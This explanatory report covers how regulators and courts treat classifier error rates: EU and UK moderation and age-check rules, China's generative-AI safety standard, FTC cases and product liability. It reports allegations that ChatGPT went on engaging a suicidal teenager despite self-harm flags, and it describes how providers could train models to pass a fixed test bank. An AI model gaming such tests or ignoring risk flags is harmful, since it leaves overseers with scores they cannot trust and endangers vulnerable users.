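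The replacement, Regulation 2026/1881, has no such limit. It still covers new material and grooming, but Parliament secured an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages. Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU legislation, gives the regulation's publication date as 28 July, which means it took effect on 31 July. The regulation runs until 3 April 2028, and providers' first reports under it are due by the end of January 2027.

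### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, extends error reporting to public content. Platforms that use software to moderate must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" for it. The largest platforms must publish these indicators twice a year and break them down by official EU language, which can reveal that a classifier works well in English but badly in Maltese.

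The Act does not define an error. Suppose software removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and 10,000 appeals succeed. The platform could report an error rate of 1% of removals or 20% of appeals. If reviewers checked a random sample of all removals and disagreed with 8%, the platform could report 8% instead. The 1% figure would also fall if the platform made appealing harder. None of the three rates includes the unlawful posts that the software missed.

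Differences in content make comparison even harder. Google's scanning figure is far lower than Yubo's, but it covers only copies of known images, so the gap is weak evidence of which company has the better software. Even one company's services can be hard to compare. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, and assessing a fake restaurant review is very different from assessing a violent video.

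The Commission has since introduced common templates, partly to make the reports comparable, according to the text reproduced by Lexaris. The templates should help with format, but platforms also enforce their own terms of service. A platform that bans all nudity will find its software's decisions easier to confirm than one that allows nudity in art. To compare the classifiers themselves, a regulator would have to test them on the same labelled posts.

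The Act sets no maximum error rate, so a published rate does not by itself establish that a platform complied with the law, though it can be used as evidence. A platform that reports a high error rate in one language for several years and changes nothing will find it hard to argue that it moderated diligently and with regard for users' rights, as the Act requires.

### Age checks and the buffer

Age checks that estimate age from a face are also classifiers. Under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, services that allow pornography must use checks that are "highly effective" at correctly determining whether a user is a child. Under Ofcom's January 2025 guidance, a highly effective check must be accurate in tests, robust in real conditions, fair to different groups, and reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence.

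Ofcom sets no minimum percentage for any of them. It accepts that facial age estimation, photo identification and several other methods can be highly effective, and it rules out simply asking users whether they are over 18. Providers must support their choice of method with test results. Without a fixed number, they have flexibility while the technology improves, but they can't be certain they have complied until Ofcom looks at their evidence.

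Estimates of age from a person's face are often wrong by several years. In tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, the best program was off by an average of 3.1 years on one large set of photographs, though newer programs may do better. If a site admitted everyone a program with that error rated as 18 or older, many 17-year-olds would get in.

Providers deal with this by setting a "challenge age" above the legal one. Anyone who appears younger than 25, for example, has to prove their age in another way. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve, average 3.1 years in size, and are equally likely to be too high or too low.

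| Challenge age | 17-year-olds admitted | 20-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 15% | 60% | 1% |
| 25 | 2% | 90% | 10% |

Raising the challenge age from 18 to 25 reduces the share of 17-year-olds admitted by a factor of 20 with the same software, but nearly all young adults then need a second check. The burden on them is modest if that check takes a minute and protects their data. But if it requires a passport, adults without one lose access to lawful material, which is a false positive problem much like the one in the libraries.

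The 2% is also an average for a single attempt, so the provider needs to limit retries. If the program overestimates one group's ages by three years, the share of that group's 17-year-olds who pass at a challenge age of 25 rises from 2% to about 10%. If tests on that group reveal the error, the provider can raise the challenge age or replace the program.

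## Accuracy standards written down in the United Kingdom and China

Ofcom's guidance on age checks and the EU's rules on moderation software do not specify an acceptable error rate. The United Kingdom and China have published pass marks for other kinds of software. For software that detects terrorism content and child sexual abuse material, the United Kingdom's pass marks are based on a grading of the developer's evidence, with no set error rate. China does set rates in its pass marks for generative AI services such as chatbots.

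### Orders to use accredited software

Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice ordering a social media, messaging or search company to deal with terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. A notice can cover private messages for CSEA but only public posts for terrorism. Ofcom can order a company to use a particular product only if Ofcom, or a body it appoints, has accredited the product as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. For CSEA, Ofcom can instead order the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find software that meets those standards.

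A company that receives the first kind of order must use the software to identify the content and swiftly take it down, or to stop people from encountering it. Ofcom explains that the company must also make any changes to its service that the software needs to work effectively. Because the duty is to use the software, a company that runs it properly would probably not breach the order when the software misses an image. Accreditation is therefore one of the few points at which anyone can require a minimum level of recall.

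Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) includes a full draft of the standards, dated 8 May. The government published the final version, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September. The Secretary of State makes the final decision on the standards and could depart from Ofcom's advice, so a developer should use the pass marks in the September document. The numbers below come from the draft.

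### How the grading works

The draft has 16 objectives, grouped under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. For each objective, the developer answers several questions and supplies evidence. An assessor awards 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and nothing if the evidence is missing or appears misleading. Then

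score = points awarded ÷ (5 × number of questions) × 100.

A product must score at least 80 on the Performance Metrics objective, which covers its test results, and at least 40 on every other objective. It must also score at least 60 on each principle and overall.

Ofcom has published illustrative questions, including 15 on technical performance. The table scores an invented product on them.

| Objective | Grades | Points | Score | Pass mark |
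|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 21 of 25 | 84 | 80 |
| Dataset quality | 5, 1, 1 | 7 of 15 | 47 | 40 |
| Reproducible performance | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 12 of 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Secondary validation (comparison with human judgement) | 5, 1, 1 | 7 of 15 | 47 | 40 |
| Technical performance as a whole | | 47 of 75 | 63 | 60 |

Suppose the product also scores 60 for fairness, 64 for robustness and 80 for maintainability. The first three principles each carry a weight of 30% and maintainability carries 10%, so the overall score is

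(0.3 × 62.7) + (0.3 × 60) + (0.3 × 64) + (0.1 × 80) = 64,

and the product passes.

The last step cannot change the outcome, because a product that scores at least 60 on each of the four principles also has a weighted average of at least 60, which is enough to pass overall. The weights would matter only if the government lowered the pass mark for a principle or raised the overall one.

### What a score of 80 means

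A score of 80 for Performance Metrics means that the developer earned 80% of the available points for its evidence, not that the software is 80% accurate. The draft sets no maximum false positive rate and no minimum recall.

The false positive rate is the only metric that Ofcom's illustrative questions require developers to report. They list recall among the "other" metrics. Ofcom's priority makes sense because Parliament included accreditation partly to protect lawful content from wrongful removal. But without a base rate, a false positive rate doesn't show how many of the software's flags would be correct.

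The developer of a classifier that finds 40% of new abuse images could score highly if it has documented that rate thoroughly, had outsiders confirm it and tracked it for over a year. This is because most of the questions under Performance Metrics concern how well the developer measured and managed errors. The main obstacle is the objective, which requires that the results show the software can detect the content and that the developer used them to decide it is suitable for deployment. An assessor could reasonably refuse high grades to a product that misses 60% of its targets, but the draft doesn't require this.

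The illustrative questions include a comparison with rival products, and full marks require comparable or better performance in key areas. However, this question falls under Secondary Validation, where the pass mark is only 40, so a product that compares badly can make up the points elsewhere.

The grading could also pass a product with poor test data. In the table, the single 1 under Performance Metrics could be for the first question, on overall performance, where a 1 means results from "limited or non-diverse datasets". Even a zero there would leave the product on exactly 80. An assessor who noticed the narrow data would probably mark down some other answers too, and a second 1 would reduce the score to 68, a fail, but the draft leaves this to the assessor's judgement.

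A good detector can fail for the opposite reason. If a small company has tested an excellent product for only four months, and nobody independent has verified the results, the product could easily receive two 1s and a score of 68. Ofcom acknowledges a risk that no product will gain accreditation, and argues that this would probably show that no applicant had sufficiently accurate technology. That doesn't follow, because applicants might have had accurate technology but kept poor records.

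### Why Ofcom decided against testing the software itself

When Ofcom consulted on the scheme in December 2024, it suggested independent performance testing as a possible second stage, in which Ofcom or a contractor would run competing products on the same dataset. The tests would have shown directly whether a product worked, but Ofcom left them out of its final advice. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns.

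Part of the reason was cost, as Ofcom noted that testing would be expensive for itself and for developers. Developers apply voluntarily, so the extra expense and complexity might deter them and leave Ofcom with little or nothing to require. In a feasibility study for Ofcom, the consultancy PUBLIC identified independent testing as the most complex and expensive part of such a scheme.

Test data would be another difficulty. In an annex to its consultation, Ofcom explained that it would need to gather both illegal and harmless material, keep it up to date, and reduce the risk that developers had already used it to build their products. The National Crime Agency asked who would supply such a dataset, check it and store it legally. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime in most circumstances, so testers can't simply buy or collect examples as they can in most other settings.

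Testing is difficult for these reasons, but graded evidence is still not an adequate substitute. A Technology Notice could lead a company to scan millions of people's private messages, and testing is a small burden compared with that. One respondent also pointed to a precedent for testing software on data that its developers never see: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs face-analysis programs that companies submit. A similar arrangement for abuse images would need a body with legal authority to hold them, which police forces and some child protection organisations already have.

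Ofcom also declined to make developers test their own products on a standard dataset. It said there would be "no straightforward way" to know whether they had done so honestly, without extra processing to improve the results. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to the test results that developers will now submit as evidence. The best reply is that full marks on the main performance question require independent verification, but a product can pass without full marks there, as the worked score shows.

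Ofcom could still have a product tested after accreditation. Before it issues a notice, it must obtain a report from an outside expert and consider whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. It expects to look at the product's false positive rate, and it will consider whether to have someone test the product's compatibility with the service. That test would be better in one respect, since the company's own traffic determines the base rate, but it is optional.

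### What the critics wanted

More than 800 people and organisations responded to the consultation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. All but a few dozen of the responses came through a campaign by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. Campaign respondents wanted the scoring to cover risks that the software creates, such as weakening end-to-end encryption or letting someone reconstruct an image from its hash. X, the social network, argued that accrediting software for encrypted services was inappropriate because the software could not scan them without compromising the encryption. Respondents including the Internet Society and Big Brother Watch asked for a human rights assessment as part of accreditation.

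Ofcom replied that it would consider most of these points before issuing a notice, when it knows which service and which messages are involved. That is reasonable for encryption, since the same program may be harmless on public posts and intrusive in private chats, but it works less well for accuracy. X also asked for continuous evaluation on its own service, and Ofcom answered that it cannot involve a particular company before it knows where the software will be used. An accredited product may therefore never have processed the kind of content it will have to classify.

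In the consultation on Ofcom's draft, Google wanted flexibility over which metrics to submit. Videntifier, which makes hash-matching software, proposed a standard test database. Cyacomb, another developer, worried that the audit would favour products already running at a large scale, and Ofcom changed some objectives to accept test evidence for products not yet deployed. After the consultation, Ofcom also raised the pass mark for Performance Metrics above the others and decided that a product failing any objective would fail the audit.

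### China's rates

China's standard is *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, obscenity, age discrimination, infringement of privacy and, for services such as medical information, seriously inaccurate content. A provider checks its training data and its model's answers against the list.

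| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Where the pass mark appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | None stated | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" | Main text |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix B |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix B |
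| Model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable | Main text |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% | Appendix B |

Unlike the British draft, the Chinese standard doesn't let a strong result in one test make up for a weak one in another. A model that refuses only 94% of the questions it should refuse fails the assessment of its outputs, even if every other answer is perfect.

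The standard's best feature is its pair of limits on refusals. A model that refused everything would meet the first limit but fail the second. The questions the model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health, so a provider can't comply by blocking every question that contains a sensitive word. The British draft has no numerical limit on false positives.

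These rates apply to data and to a model's behaviour, not to classifiers. The standard requires providers to use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect illegal or unhealthy input from users, but it sets no required recall for these methods. It also defines "model-generated content" as the model's output before any further processing, so a service that filters its outputs well may give users far fewer bad answers than the 90% pass mark suggests.

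The standard implies only a modest requirement for classifiers that filter training data. Suppose 5% of the items from a source are unacceptable, the most the standard allows. A filter that removed about a fifth of them, and nothing else, would make the data 96% acceptable. For 98% of the data to actually be acceptable, the filter would need a recall of about 60%. If the provider uses the same classifier to filter the data and then to check it, the check will find almost nothing wrong, because the remaining bad items are the ones the classifier doesn't recognise. This may be why the drafters set a higher pass mark for checks by software than for checks by people, though the human check is more informative even with its lower pass mark.

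### A recommended standard with official uses

The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard rather than a mandatory one, so a provider whose model scores 89% has not broken a law for that reason alone.

Although GB/T 45654-2025 is formally only a recommended standard, it has more force than that in practice. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. According to its introduction, the standard supports this filing, as well as testing and evaluation. An official reviewing a filing can use the standard's numbers as a benchmark, and a provider that fell short would probably have to explain why or improve its model.

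The numbers also differ in status. The main text requires the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers. The other rates appear only in Appendix B, which offers assessment methods "for reference". Under the main text, the model "shall" refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all the others, with no tolerance for error. Read alone, this is a duty of result for both kinds of question, which no current model could meet. Appendix B's test allows a 5% error rate for each kind. A provider could argue strongly that the drafters intended this tolerance, but an official could still object to a particular answer.

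It is hard to know how strictly officials apply the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research group that published the English translation, notes that it is "unclear how enforceable" the more stringent measures are, given the competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release models. Several of those companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, so the pass marks are probably achievable but may not be demanding.

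### What a 90% pass rate can hide

The 90% figure comes from questions that providers write to provoke bad answers, so it doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary conversations contains one. It also doesn't show that severe failures are rare, because an ageist joke and a guide to planning an attack each count as one failure.

A model can pass while failing every question on one subject. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing answers, with at least 50 on promoting terrorism or extremism. Suppose a provider's bank contains exactly 2,000 questions, including 50 on that subject, and its model answers those 50 unacceptably and all the others acceptably. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 25 of the 50, so the model would score about 97.5%.

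The refusal test might not catch the problem either. Its bank needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of 17 subjects. If the model answered all 20 questions about terrorism and refused the other 480, it would answer about 12 in a sample of 300. The limit is 15, so it would usually pass.

The gap is wider for biological or chemical weapons, because none of the 31 risks mentions instructions for making them, although broad items such as endangering national security could cover them. A provider could therefore follow the list with very few questions on the subject, or none. Even 50 questions without a failure would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 6%, by the rule of three.

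The standard separately requires providers to announce a rule for taking measures, such as suspending service, against users who enter illegal or unhealthy content repeatedly or a certain number of times in a day. This could reduce the damage from a model that fails on one risky question in ten. But the standard lets providers choose the number, and none of its tests measures how often a determined user succeeds.

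### Training to the test

Any published pass mark gives a company a reason to improve its score without improving its product. The Chinese standard makes this easier because providers write the test questions themselves. It also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, and it doesn't require the final assessment to use different questions. A model that has learned to handle 2,000 particular questions may still fail when someone rephrases them.

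Providers must update the question banks at least once a month, which helps if the new questions are substantially different. They could still leave the borderline questions that a model is most likely to get wrong out of both the "refuse" and "answer" banks. An official who wants to know how well a model performs should test it on questions the provider has never seen.

The British approach instead gives developers an incentive to raise their scores by writing better reports, and Ofcom's illustrative questions show what an assessor wants to read. Some of that work would also improve the product, since a company has to find its errors before it can describe them. But a developer that spends its budget on documentation could score higher than one that spends it on improving recall.

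Ofcom's strongest reason for not setting a number is that its standards must cover very different products. A false positive rate that is easy to achieve with hash matching may be impossible for a grooming classifier. But Ofcom expects to sort products into categories during accreditation, so it could recommend a maximum false positive rate and a minimum recall for each category, and keep using the graded evidence to check how developers measured them. The Chinese standard has the opposite problem, because it applies one pass mark to 31 different harms. Its drafters could keep the 90% pass mark for minor harms and require a separate test for the most severe, with several hundred unseen questions on each harm and no failures allowed.

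## Liability and enforcement when a classifier fails

Software that is accredited or has met a published pass mark will still make errors, and some will hurt people. When that happens, regulators and courts tend to look beyond the error to what the operator claimed about the tool, how it tested the tool, what it knew about the errors and how it responded.

### Overstated accuracy

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for deceptive or unfair practices. A company must have evidence for a claim about its product's performance when it makes the claim, so an unsupported claim can break the law even if nobody proves it false. The FTC cases described here all ended in settlements, so no court has tested the FTC's allegations.

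Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Until June 2024, it advertised the tool as 98% accurate and trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. The advertised figure came from the students' results on academic text. On other text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-generated passages. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language writing, but never tested it on such text.

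The FTC announced the case as a contrast between 98% and 53% accuracy, but the 53% is recall, the share of AI-written texts the tool caught. In its complaint, the FTC also calls the tool barely better than a coin toss, which is unfair because a coin would wrongly flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5% accuracy and 53.2% recall come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. The tool still fell far short of what Workado advertised, and a buyer who wanted to catch AI-written copy would have missed nearly half of it.

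The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order also required Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement, but it imposes no fine, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, reasoning that the duty to hold evidence was enough. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says the order proposed earlier that year would have made Workado publish a description of its evidence. The final order doesn't include this requirement, so customers still can't check the evidence themselves.

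Evolv sells walk-through scanners that are supposed to detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. More than 800 American schools used them. The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

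The FTC does not say what the 50% is a share of. Very few pupils carry weapons, so if half the alarms had been genuine, the scanner would have performed remarkably well. More likely, it stopped about half of the people who walked through, which would be 500 pupils every morning in a school of 1,000.

Evolv had also advertised a test by a "fully independent" sports security centre. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the allegation that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the centre to remove unfavourable information from the report.

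The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a court granted that December, requires Evolv to have evidence for any claim about detection or false alarms. It also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, but excluded those that had run a pilot of at least 30 days or bought 15 or more scanners, presumably because they had a better chance to see how the scanners performed. Nobody got a refund because, as Ferguson explains, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC cannot obtain money under the provision it used here. He thought even the right to cancel was at the edge of the FTC's authority.

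The order does not require the scanners to find more knives. Evolv said afterwards that the FTC had not challenged the core efficacy of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. That statement fairly describes the order but understates the complaint, which alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

A company can also face enforcement over a claim about its classifier that doesn't include a number. NGL Labs ran an app that let teenagers receive anonymous messages, and it told parents that "world class AI content moderation" would filter out bullying. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), filed jointly with the Los Angeles district attorney, cites a news outlet's test in which the filter let through "You're ugly" and "Everyone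 hates you". Another outlet found that the filter did not block threatening messages with knife emojis.

"You're ugly" is about as easy a test as a bullying filter can face, although these tests didn't measure the filter's recall and any filter will miss something. The complaint also alleges that NGL read some of the press reports, received hundreds of complaints from parents and young people about harm, and changed neither the app nor its claims. In its guidance on the case, the FTC said that claims about AI are not "puffery", the vague boasting that the law ignores. "World class" on its own might be puffery, but people can check whether an app filters out bullying as promised.

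NGL and its founders agreed to pay $5 million. The FTC also announced a ban on offering the app to anyone under 18 and on misrepresenting what AI can filter. The payment is a poor measure of what overstating a filter's abilities would cost by itself, because the complaint also covered fake messages, unclear subscription charges and the collection of children's data.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences, and told staff not to reveal this to customers. The FTC sued the company in December 2023 for unfairness rather than deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, and shoppers could hardly avoid a system they didn't know about.

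Employees added tens of thousands of faces to a watchlist, often from blurry photographs. When the software reported a match, employees were usually told to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The FTC alleges that employees followed, searched, and publicly accused customers because of false matches.

A longer watchlist makes false matches more likely even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software wrongly matches two faces once in a million comparisons. If it compares each shopper with 100 faces, one shopper in 10,000 triggers a false alert. With 20,000 faces, about one in 50 does. Rite Aid had told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

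Rite Aid should have noticed the problem from its own logs. In one five-day period, the system reported the same person more than 900 times in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. A photograph that staff in the Bronx had uploaded produced over 1,000 alerts in several months, 99% of them from around Los Angeles. Even without a labelled test set, it was clear that most of those alerts were wrong. But according to the FTC, Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches and did not require employees to use the button for reporting a "bad match". False matches were also more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones.

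Rite Aid also had no evidence from its suppliers that the software was accurate. One supplier's contract expressly disclaimed any promise of accuracy, and the FTC says Rite Aid never asked whether anyone had tested the software. Such a disclaimer may protect the supplier from its customer's claims, but it is evidence against a customer that uses the software without testing it.

Rite Aid "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about facial recognition and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Alder, editor of The HIPAA Journal. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms it developed from them. Before using any other automated biometric security system, the company must have proof that the system is accurate. It must then keep testing the system,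 tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them, and investigate their complaints. If it has reason to believe that inaccuracy is contributing to a risk of harm, it must shut the system down.

The order sets no maximum false positive rate. That makes sense for a company whose main failing was not knowing its rate, but it leaves Rite Aid to judge when errors have become a risk of harm.

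### "Maximum possible accuracy" in credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is more demanding. It requires companies that sell credit reports to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The word "reasonable" makes this a duty of care, but the procedures must still aim for the highest accuracy possible.

TransUnion, one of the largest credit reporting companies, sold an add-on that warned businesses if a customer's name matched a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. The add-on compared only first and last names. In 2011, a California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report listed him as a potential match. Ramirez sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people with alerts on their files.

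The software made the same kind of errors as a classifier looking for a very rare target, although it followed a matching rule and had not learned from examples. If one car buyer in ten million is really on the list and one in 10,000 shares a name with someone who is, the software will produce about 1,000 wrong alerts for every correct one. Fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of adults share a full date of birth, so checking birth dates as well would leave roughly one wrong alert for every ten correct ones. The added check would miss some listed people whose birth dates are recorded incorrectly or not at all, but a company could have a person review those cases.

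A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully failed to follow reasonable procedures and awarded the class more than $60 million. TransUnion's position was especially weak because another federal appeals court had already upheld a verdict against it over the same kind of matching, in *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010). TransUnion changed the wording of its alerts to say "potential match" but kept comparing only names.

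In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court decided who could sue and left the finding about TransUnion's procedures in place. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members to businesses, and the Court held that these people had suffered a concrete injury similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in their files, but no business had seen them during the period in question, and the Court held by five votes to four that these members could not recover damages in federal court. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was not literally false, but the Court held that a misleading label was harmful enough to support a suit. An operator therefore can't rely on cautious wording if its customers will treat a flag as a confirmed match.

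The ruling limits who can sue over a classifier's errors, as *Dinerstein* limited claims by hospital patients, but it does not make the errors lawful. The FTC and other regulators do not have to show that each person on a list was injured.

### Flags as evidence of what the operator knew

TransUnion learned about its errors from a lawsuit, but a classifier can also alert its operator to danger as it runs, and those alerts may later become evidence. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, raises this issue.

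Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

According to the complaint by Adam's parents, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The parents allege that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. They also allege that one of the last photographs Adam uploaded, which showed imminent danger, received a self-harm score of 0%. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on how the model should handle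 conversations about suicide.

The complaint describes one apparent miss and hundreds of apparent catches, and the catches are a greater legal risk for OpenAI. OpenAI could defend the miss as the sort of error any classifier makes, but that defence doesn't work for a correct flag that led to no action.

It is less clear whether a flag counts as knowledge. If no employee saw the scores, OpenAI could argue that nobody there knew about Adam, and that a single score of 51% means little when most people who mention self-harm are not in immediate danger. The parents can answer that the pattern matters more than any one message. If the scores were well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten messages scoring 90% concerned self-harm, only two or three of the 23 highest-scoring flags would have been wrong. Under negligence law, what a company should have known also matters, and OpenAI built the system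 that produced the scores.

The numbers above are the parents' allegations. OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that he had been at risk long before he used the product. At that time, no judge or jury had made findings about the flags, the design or the cause of his death.

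The FTC's case in *Rite Aid* rested largely on what the company had failed to measure. That is a good reason to doubt lawyers who conclude that a company is safer if it doesn't run such a classifier or doesn't keep the scores. It is more sensible for the company to decide before launch what happens at each score, who reviews repeated flags from one person, and how quickly. If the company can't act on a flag, it should be able to explain why it collects that flag.

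### Is one expected miss a defect?

Product liability can apply even to a careful company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It also treats a company that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer.

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. A breach of privacy is not enough on its own, so a patient whose name a de-identification program missed would normally have to rely on data protection law. A claim under the directive is more likely when a filter fails to stop something that leads to an injury.

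A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the maker of a filter for self-harm content discloses that it has 99% recall, and so expects it to miss one such item in 100. A child is then injured after seeing an item the filter missed.

The injured child has a good textual argument. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7 requires courts to consider "any failure of the product to fulfil that purpose". The directive's introductory paragraphs give a smoke alarm as an example, and few people would consider a smoke alarm sound if it failed to detect one fire in 100.

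*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the previous directive, from 1985, also helps the child. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Between 1% and 3% of donated blood carried the virus, and for part of the period no test could detect it. The High Court still held that the infected blood was defective, because the public, unlike doctors, did not know about the risk and was entitled to expect clean blood.

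The maker would reply that the failure is only one of the circumstances a court must consider. The test also concerns what the public is entitled to expect, not what this child hoped for. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), another English judge took a more forgiving view of an artificial hip that broke after three years. He held that it was not defective, because no such product is perfectly safe and its risks have to be weighed against its benefits. Every filter misses some material, so treating each miss as a defect would make every filter defective and, in effect, make its maker liable for any harm caused by what got through.

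In 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Boston Scientific* that when a group of pacemakers had an abnormally high risk of failing, each one could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty.

That approach suits classifiers better than the blood case does, because every copy of a filter is the same and misses the same items, while an infected bag of blood differs from a clean one. It makes sense to compare the filter's miss rate with the rate people are entitled to expect from such a product. By that standard, one miss at 99% recall does not by itself make a filter defective, but a filter would be defective if comparable filters caught far more, if its recall collapsed for messages in one language, or if its maker had advertised that it "blocks all harmful content". The directive counts a product's presentation among the relevant circumstances,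 so an exaggerated claim that interests the FTC can also raise the safety standard in Europe. The blood case still suggests that a miss rate known only to engineers may not lower what the public is entitled to expect.

The directive also makes such cases easier to bring. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with limits to protect trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

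If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a court may presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, and good test records give it a way to do so. A maker that has lost its records may start the case with a presumption against it.

Two defences offer makers only limited protection when a classifier fails. In most countries, a maker can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this hardly covers a miss rate the maker had measured. A maker can also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from the maker's own updates or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A company that controls a filter's updates and ignores drift could lose that defence. A filter does not become defective just because a better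 one becomes available.

### The American test for design defects

American law usually distinguishes manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its design, and design defects, which all units share. A miss by a correctly installed classifier fits the second category. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Courts weigh costs against risks, much as in the Hand formula.

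To establish liability for an expected miss, the injured person therefore has to identify a better design, such as a lower threshold or a rule that pauses a conversation after repeated flags, and show that it would have prevented the injury. Suppose a filter with 95% recall missed a message, and an alternative with 99% recall catches everything the first filter does. The alternative would catch four of every five messages that the first one misses, so it would probably have caught this one. If its recall were 97%, it would catch only two in five, and the statistics alone would not prove the case. Either side could settle whether the alternative would have caught the message by running it on the actual message, if someone has kept it.

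California, where the Raines sued, is more favourable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which resembles the European test. Alternatively, they can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker, which has the test results, must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

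American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the app was defective.

### Records an operator should be able to produce

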